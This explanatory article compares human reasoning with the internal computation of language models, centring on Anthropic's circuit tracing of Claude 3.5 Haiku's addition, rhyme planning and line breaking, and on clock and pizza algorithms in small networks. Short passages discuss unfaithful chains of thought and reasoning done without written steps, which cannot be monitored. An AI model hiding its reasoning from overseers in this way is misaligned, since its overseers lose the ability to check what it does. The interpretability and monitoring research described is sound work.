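# Human-like language model outputs produced by inhuman internal computation

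## Text, character and network: what is being compared with a human

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, using a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, and much of their output reads as though a person had written it. But researchers who study the inside of these networks have found cases where the steps leading to an answer differ sharply from the steps a person would take. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach.

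People talking about "the AI" usually don't distinguish between the text on the screen, the character who seems to be speaking, and the network that computes which words come next. So when a model produces a sentence that a person could have written, it is hard to say what this shows about how the model produced it.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given the tokens so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as a conditional probability distribution,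 P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over several words after "My favourite colour is".

To produce a whole paragraph, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. During pre-training, the main phase of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Later phases adjust the parameters further, for instance towards answers that human raters prefer, but the network still produces probabilities for one token at a time.

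A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the tokens so far and produces probabilities for the next one. Each token becomes a list of numbers called a vector, and successive layers update the vectors using the tokens that came before. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. The numbers at these intermediate stages are the network's internal activations. All the processing between the end of a question and the first token of the answer happens in these activations rather than in words.

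Researchers can read every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but interpreting the activations is harder. A single unit (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things, so much recent work looks for features, patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as sarcasm. Training produced the steps that these activations carry out without anyone designing them, and Anthropic's own researchers describe those steps as initially inscrutable.

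### One pass, and many passes with notes

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do in a single forward pass. To multiply 347 × 28, a person with a pencil writes 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, then adds the two to get 9,716. A model that answers immediately must compute the opening digits of 9,716 in one forward pass, without writing down the partial products. If the model writes them out first, they become part of the context and later passes can use them. Reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer is called a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to produce a long one before they reply.

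*State over Tokens* (2025) gives the reason why this helps. Each pass has a bounded capacity, and the tokens are the only thing that persists from one pass to the next, so the written text has to carry the state of the whole computation. (In practice the software keeps earlier activations in memory to save time, but these follow from the tokens and add no information.)

Models can still answer many questions correctly with very little output. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models with no built-in reasoning phase scored between 68 and 95 per cent on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice benchmarks, when limited to 32 tokens per answer. This limit only approximates a single pass, since a 32-token answer takes 32 passes, but it leaves no room for a worked solution. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety group Redwood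 Research, uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a task a model can complete half the time with no written reasoning, measuring length by the time a person typically needs. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, did the same for easy mathematics problems, but a language model estimated the human times, a weakness that the post's author pointed out.

The group is interested in safety, because nobody can monitor reasoning that is never written down. It also suggests that models which reason at length without writing might drift further from human patterns of thought, because the patterns of human text would no longer constrain their reasoning. That is a conjecture, but it shows why a chain of thought and a forward pass need separate treatment. Training on human prose pushes the tokens in a chain of thought to resemble that prose, but it puts no such pressure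 on the network's activations.

A human-looking chain of thought also does not settle how the model got its answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists the ways it can mislead: the written steps may be wrong, they may not be what caused the answer, and later forward passes may ignore them. Researchers can test whether the steps affect the answer by altering them and checking whether the answer changes. A chain of thought that describes the computation behind the answer is called "faithful", but even a faithful one leaves out detail. When a model writes "6,940 + 2,776 = 9,716", for example, the text does not show how the forward passes did the addition.

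### The speaker and the network

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story written in part by a version of Claude that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post. David has quietly been seeking the same post for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. The text is a few sentences long. The characters are Linda and David, and perhaps the implied author, and it makes sense to discuss what David wants and what Linda fails to suspect. The network assigned probabilities to tokens. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to David but fraught to attribute them to the network.

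A chatbot has the same structure. Its developers give the network a text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's lines. On this account the Assistant is also a character, though its developers have worked hard to shape its traits. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a network that writes "I like you" to a user when the speaker is a friendly persona, and would write a promise to destroy the same user if the speaker were Darth Vader. Forum writers call such a speaker a simulacrum, and the plainer term is simulated character. Shanahan and colleagues use "simulator" for the network together with the sampling procedure and the user interface. "Predictor" refers to the trained network alone.

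Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why the distinction matters. A person who plays the answering side thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object need not choose one. It can make each "yes" or "no" fit the answers already given, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Every line of the transcript could have come from a human player, even though there was no secret object. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as an experiment, and they add that the chatbot can easily be made to keep to one object by having it record its choice in a hidden note.

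Character and predictor can also differ in ability. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the predictor has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce, but no goals of its own, not even simulated ones. A mistake in the text can therefore come from either the character or the predictor. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may believe the claim. Marks and colleagues, who give this example, compare a chatbot's odder errors to the author's false belief, attributing them to limits of the network rather than of the Assistant it is portraying.

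### Same sum, different method

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard vocabulary for this kind of question, using a supermarket cash register as his example. A description at the computational level covers what the machine computes and why. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those four conditions are enough to define addition, whatever the machine is made of.

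The algorithmic level describes how the numbers are represented and the procedure that works on that representation. The implementation level describes the physical parts, which may be gears, transistors or nerve cells. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, one standard method for never losing at noughts and crosses runs equally well on a computer and on a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

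A pupil, an abacus operator and a pocket calculator all get 85 when they add 47 and 38, so they share a description at the computational level. The pupil adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and adds the tens. An operator trained on the Japanese abacus starts from the left, adding 30 to 47 to make 77, then adds 8 by taking away 2 and adding 1 to the tens column. Marr noted that most pocket calculators work in decimal, and he thought that a child who carries digits "may be using the same algorithm" as a cash register, in quite different hardware. A general-purpose computer usually converts the numbers to binary and adds 101111 to 100110. The shared answer therefore guarantees a match at the computational level, but whether two systems use the same algorithm has to be checked separately.

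*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It puts next-token prediction at the computational level, the representations and procedures the network has acquired at the algorithmic level, and the network's units and weights at the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware completely and can write down every matrix multiplication in a forward pass, but don't know what procedure those multiplications carry out. The word "mechanism" refers to this unknown procedure, the sequence of internal steps by which a network gets from input to output. The physical difference between brains and chips is not in dispute.

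Training on human text may push a network's mechanism towards the human one. Marks and colleagues write that a model needs to understand the algorithm for long multiplication to predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28. Marr's observation that different algorithms can perform the same computation counts against this, since training scores only the probabilities, and any procedure that yields the right ones scores equally well. The pressure towards human methods is strongest where the text shows the method, as in a worked solution, and weakest where people write down only the result. Nor does training a network only to predict words mean that it must be doing something crude. Keller and Eisenmann call that inference a misconception and compare training with evolution, whose simple criteria of survival and reproduction led to territorial defence and social bonds.

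### Three senses of "human-level"

The phrase "human-level" can describe a model's output, profile or process. Human-level output means that the text is as good as a person's on the tasks tested. A human-level profile means that the model succeeds, fails and needs more effort on the same tasks as a person does, and makes similar kinds of mistakes. A human-level process means that the model produces the text through the same steps a person would take.

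An old result on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, suggests that human-level output can come from an inhuman process. Ku and colleagues report that when the model had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time if the answer was 29. People do not show such a gap, and the model can hardly have been counting as they do, because anyone who counts to 30 passes 29 on the way. A tester who used only lists of 30 would have missed this and judged the output human-level. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to 30 being more common than 29 in ordinary text, an effect they trace to training on next-token prediction. The conclusion that GPT-4 counted differently from people is inferred from its errors, not from an examination of its internals, and newer models may well count both lists correctly. Marks and colleagues mention similar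 oddities, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 from models that are otherwise strong at mathematics.

A model's outputs can also resemble people's when the process behind them is unknown. Ku and colleagues show that GPT-4's probability estimates for related events break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do. Two quite different procedures could produce that pattern.

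Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, claim that simulated characters are human-level. They mean that, whatever the predictor itself may be, the characters have roughly the abilities of the people whose writing it learned from. Researchers can test this as a claim about output by sampling text. To test it as a claim about profile, they need human and model answers to the same questions, both easy and hard. It is harder to test as a claim about process, because a character does no computing apart from the network's, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

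## Tracing a deployed model: how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024 that its customers were then using. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to follow a network's steps from input to output, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku. Both papers include the sum 36 + 59. Two-digit addition suits the method because there are only 10,000 possible questions, so the researchers could see how each part of the network responds to all of them.

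### A readable copy of the network

This type of language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, process the information at each position. Few neurons have a single meaning, so a wiring diagram of individual neurons would be nearly unreadable.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLP layers do using units that people can interpret more easily, called features. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the output of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the transcoder for failing to match the original MLP outputs and for having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average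 token. Researchers look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and reuse the original model's attention patterns, which record how much each position drew on each earlier one. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it doesn't show that the two reach the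 output in the same way.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is a × w, where a is how active s is on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. With the attention patterns fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of the weights of the edges running into it. A researcher can therefore start at the answer and work backwards, finding at each step which features contributed and how much.

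A raw graph can have millions of edges. An automatic step removes the weak nodes, which cuts the total number of nodes roughly tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes still remain, so the researchers group features that play the same role on that prompt. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can become a single box. The researchers do this by hand because no automated method they tried worked well enough.

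So far this is only a hypothesis about the copy. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value, then checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They settled their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, and put most weight on changes in the model's output because the procedure guarantees some of the agreement among internal features.

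### Two routes to 95

The researchers gave the model the text "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it produced the next token, 95. For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activity over all sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. A feature that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular grid.

One path through the network uses approximate values. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for totals near 92. The labels are approximate readings of the plots, so they don't quite agree.

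A parallel path works out the last digit of the sum, regardless of its size. Features for a number ending in 9 feed features for adding something that ends in 9. These feed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which feeds features for totals ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup-table feature, and note that many people have memorised the same one-digit addition table. Another path, of moderate precision, helps narrow down the sum's size. The paths converge on features for totals ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

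Nothing in the traced steps corresponds to carrying a one, although the model described carrying when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

The network's design explains the lookup table. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if their sum passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 must equal its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4, because the same four contributions appear on each side. So if both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 pass the threshold, 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must pass it too, and the feature will also respond to a total of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, with features for particular pairs of inputs, before it can represent the total. Ameisen and colleagues found that step in the lookup-table features. People may use a one-digit table for quite different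 reasons.

The team then suppressed parts of the circuit in the real model:

| Change to the network | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Suppress the "ends in 6" features | 98 |
| Suppress the "ends in 9" features | 91 |
| Suppress the 6-and-9 lookup features | Spread over a range of about five numbers |
| Suppress the features for totals ending in 95 | Spread over a wider band |

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the whole last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two routes are separate. The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, as if the network had added 9 to 9. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into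 such numbers.

### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

The method works because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, any other number with the same last digit as the total is more than 5 away from the estimate, so the total is the closest candidate. With an estimate of 92 for 36 + 59, the nearest candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, which are 7, 3 and 13 away, so the answer is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

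A worse estimate can make the answer wrong by ten. If the network had estimated 88, the method would give 85, which is 3 away, instead of 95, which is 7 away. The last digit would still be right. A person who forgets to carry in the schoolbook algorithm also gets 85, so a teacher couldn't tell from the answer alone which method had gone wrong.

Rounding each number to the nearest five always gives a good enough estimate, because it moves each number by at most 2 and so moves the total by at most 4. Rounding to the nearest ten can fail. For 34 + 54 it gives 30 + 50 = 80, and the closest number to 80 that ends in 8 is 78, but the true total is 88. The estimate also accounts for the carry. In the schoolbook algorithm, the 9 in 95 comes from 3 + 5 + 1. Here the estimate uses all of 36 and 59, so it already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

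Claude 3.5 Haiku only loosely follows the rule of choosing the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, although 88 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 8. "Near 92" is a label for a range of totals, and other features also affect the result, including some for numbers that begin with 9. More accurately, each feature is a heuristic that raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and the answer that best fits all of them becomes the most probable. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the features that estimate size leave a range of about five numbers, as the suppression experiment suggests, the last digit can pick out at most one.

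Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. Earlier studies had described other models as using a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues suggest "graph of heuristics" instead, because simple heuristics about the inputs feed more complex ones about the output.

### Citations and astronomical tables

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in a lot of text with no addition sign. One example is a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier periods last 38 to 39 minutes and the current one starts at minute 6, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a business table in which a cost column rises by about $9,000 a row.

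In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The volumes are annual and the first appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction and found five features they recognised from plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. When they replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

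Someone writing out a reference copies the year from the article, but the model doesn't have the article, so it has to infer the year by arithmetic from the preceding text. A librarian whose copy was missing the year could do the same calculation, but would have to think of it first. The finished citation doesn't show that the year was calculated.

The swap also suggests that the model does more than recall memorised answers to common sums. The same component contributes to results in a bare sum, a table and a bibliography, and it can contribute to a longer calculation too. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards an answer of 9, but when other features represent a further multiplication, they also feed the steps that lead to 27. Researchers have not yet explained how the network works out that a citation calls for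 addition and which numbers to add.

### Texas, a rabbit and a diagnosis

Several of the other cases that Lindsey and colleagues traced look much more like what a person would do.

In the simplest example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas and then of its capital, but a model might have memorised the whole sentence. The attribution graph includes the Texas step. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to favour Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it name things that weren't capitals.

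The team then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the network uses the state to find the capital. But the graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so both the two-step route and a shortcut contribute to the answer.

Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that the model does not plan ahead when it writes rhymes. They expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end of the line. They gave it the start of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line.

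Lindsey and colleagues tested whether those features affect the model's output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Steering at other positions had no effect. The features also affected the words before the rhyme, since "rabbit" helped produce the "like" that sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

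The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other poems or the model sometimes improvises.

The third case is a medical prompt about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "pre-eclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for it were active. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for an alternative diagnosis, bile-duct and gallbladder disorders, were also active.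 When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked about loss of appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

Medical students learn to reason in a similar way, by forming hypotheses and then asking what would distinguish them. Lindsey and colleagues note that the symptoms here were textbook ones, and their other medical examples are less clear-cut. In one, a man has swollen ankles and gets short of breath, and the model suggests asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the researchers found no clear sign in the graph that the network was comparing the two diagnoses.

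### What the mixture implies

These cases show that language models don't always compute in an alien way. Using one method on one model, Lindsey and colleagues found that it does a sum by a route schools don't teach, but answers a geography question through the same intermediate fact a person would use. They describe the new systems as reminiscent of human intelligence in some ways and entirely alien in others.

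The resemblance depends on how closely one looks. Dallas to Texas to Austin matches a human train of thought at the level of the labelled boxes, but the two-step route and the shortcut run together in a single forward pass, much as the two routes do in the sum. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied. The sum also looks partly human, because the model uses a memorised table of one-digit sums. People don't always use the schoolbook algorithm for mental arithmetic either, so a fair comparison needs data on how they add.

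A model can also develop a human-looking step without imitating people. A poem doesn't show how the poet wrote it, so a network trained to predict poems gets no direct lesson in choosing the rhyme first. The network could still arrive at this method because it works. A line that has to make sense and end in a rhyme is easier to write if the ending is chosen first, whether the writer is a person or a network. On this reading, the similarity comes from the task. The sum fits this explanation too, since a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write down a carry. But this interpretation rests on a handful of cases, and nobody has tested it by tracing a large and representative set of tasks.

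### Counting characters without seeing the page

Anthropic later traced the same model on a task that people do by eye, which is breaking lines of text to fit a maximum width, as in many emails, legal rulings and code files. A person can see when the next word won't fit, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to infer the width and keep count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku put the breaks in the right places with high probability, for every width they tried between 15 and 150 characters.

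In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

The network begins by adding up the lengths of the tokens in the line so far. Ten features together represent the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The internal states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. ("Manifold" in the title is the mathematical term for such a curve.) A similar curve represents the width of the line.

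The network then has to compare the character count with the line width. Certain attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on, in effect rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. Each such head responds strongly as the end of the line approaches. One head alone could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate, much as several rough features do in the sum.

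Finally, the network combines the space remaining on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from the words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues used such a boundary to predict real line breaks, it scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also found that erasing the six dimensions of the character count seriously hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the count from a different position changed whether the model broke the line. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

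People don't need any of this when they write on a card, but the researchers do see a likeness to animals. Mice have place cells, which are active when the animal is in a particular location, and boundary cells, which are active at a particular distance from a wall. The features for the character count and the space remaining behave similarly. The widening ranges also resemble the way animals perceive number, with less precision for larger quantities.

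### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample. Even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic says that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work.

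The selection matters for the comparison with people because the method can only show steps that somebody managed to label, and whatever the transcoder fails to capture goes into the error nodes. In one failed case, the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. If the steps that nobody can label are also the least human ones, then the successful cases overstate the model's likeness to people, but there is currently no way to check this.

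The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", the graph traces the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model found that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In the sum, likewise, the graph does not explain how the model fetched the two numbers to the equals sign.

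The feature labels can also be wrong. Even in addition, where every case could be checked, the researchers first thought the 6-and-9 lookup feature meant "the total ends in 5". Their interventions also often had to be stronger than anything that happens in normal use. In one experiment, swapping "opposite" for "synonym" took six times the usual activation. A network pushed that far may behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. These objections weaken the finer details of the addition circuit more than its outline. The evidence for two separate routes comes from effects in the real model, and the 1995-to-1998 swap confirms the lookup feature's role in a different setting.

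Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model by the standards of 2024, and developers have since trained much more capable ones. Neither paper shows that these newer models add in the same way.

### Rhymes and reasoning in other models

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outside researchers could then look for the same mechanisms in those models, but they could not repeat the original experiments because Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder remain private.

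*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) extends this kind of tracing to a model trained to reason at length. It includes a graph for the moment when the model, partway through a problem about number bases, writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. The largest contributions to that word came from features that promote words used for backtracking. A person who writes "wait" has usually noticed something, but the graph doesn't establish that an earlier step in the model had detected a mistake.

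HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the line-break analysis on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported a disagreement with Anthropic's account. The curve may therefore differ between models.

The rhyme result has had the most scrutiny, and the findings are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a plan for the next rhyme would be useful, but not after the second line, when the couplet's rhyme is already complete. The matching feature in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B is never active on line breaks, and steering the model at those positions does not change the rhyme.

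In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen (who also co-wrote the Anthropic papers) amplified rhyme features in the Qwen-3 family of models. In the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the line and some of the words before it, although they do not count the earlier changes as planning backwards from the goal.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given property from a model's activations. A probe at the line break predicted the rhyme better than one at the first word of the next line. In the Gemma 3 family, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the one-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it, and the activations at the line break might simply store the sound of the line that has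 just ended.

The strictest test, in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), was negative. Jacopin looked for the effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word appeared as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change. He had searched for features that directly promote a given word, so he might have missed features that hold a plan. He therefore also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

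Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the effect occurs, not as a refutation of the original result. His models were roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than his estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Together with the Qwen and Gemma results, this suggests that planning a rhyme at the line break appears only in larger models. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B showed the effect and Llama 3.1 8B did not.

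## Small networks with known algorithms: same answers, different methods

The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku cover only part of what the model does. Researchers can explain much more of a tiny network trained from scratch on one exactly defined task. The usual choice is modular addition, where a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Most people would add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12. A network trained only on questions and correct answers need not use this method.

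### Adding by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on addition mod 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and kept the rest as a test. The network soon got every training question right but failed on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking".

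The team then worked out the method from the network's weights. The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, an hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

The network stores each number a as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, cos wa and sin wa, where w is the angle for one unit. It adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

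cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

On the clock, 9 has coordinates (0, −1) and 5 has (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60 degrees.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. If the 113 numbers were spaced in order around a single circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as high. The trained network uses five circles, on which adding 1 moves a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps out of 113. On the 52-step circle, adjacent numbers are almost half a turn apart. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would have a total score of 5 and its neighbours about −2.

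Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Its predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and better when they removed everything except those five. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas the account predicts raised the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 3 per cent.

The network's method also changed during training. At first it memorised the training questions. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, rotation gradually took over from memorisation, while the answers to those questions stayed correct. Accuracy on new questions jumped only later, as training removed what remained of the memorised solution.

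### Averaging instead of rotating

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and described a second one. They trained transformers on addition mod 59. The clock method requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention layers can do. In some networks, they fixed the attention pattern so that it did not depend on the input. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and answered correctly, but the researchers concluded that the networks were averaging the two points instead.

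For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25). It lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270, and doubling 210 gives 420, which again means 2 o'clock. The general formula for the midpoint is:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets gives the direction, which depends only on the sum. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees and the midpoint for 9 + 5 is at 210, on the same line. Doubling sends both angles to 60. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, so the team called this method the pizza. A network can double the angle without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ordinary neurons.

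The factor in front of the bracket gives the distance from the centre, and it depends on a − b. It carries through to the scores. The clock gives candidate c a score of cos w(a + b − c), while the pizza gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c). On a 12-hour clock with a single circle, the correct answer 2 would get these scores:

| Sum | Hours apart | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
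| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The extra factor shrinks all the candidates' scores equally, so the correct one still scores highest. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles solves this, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

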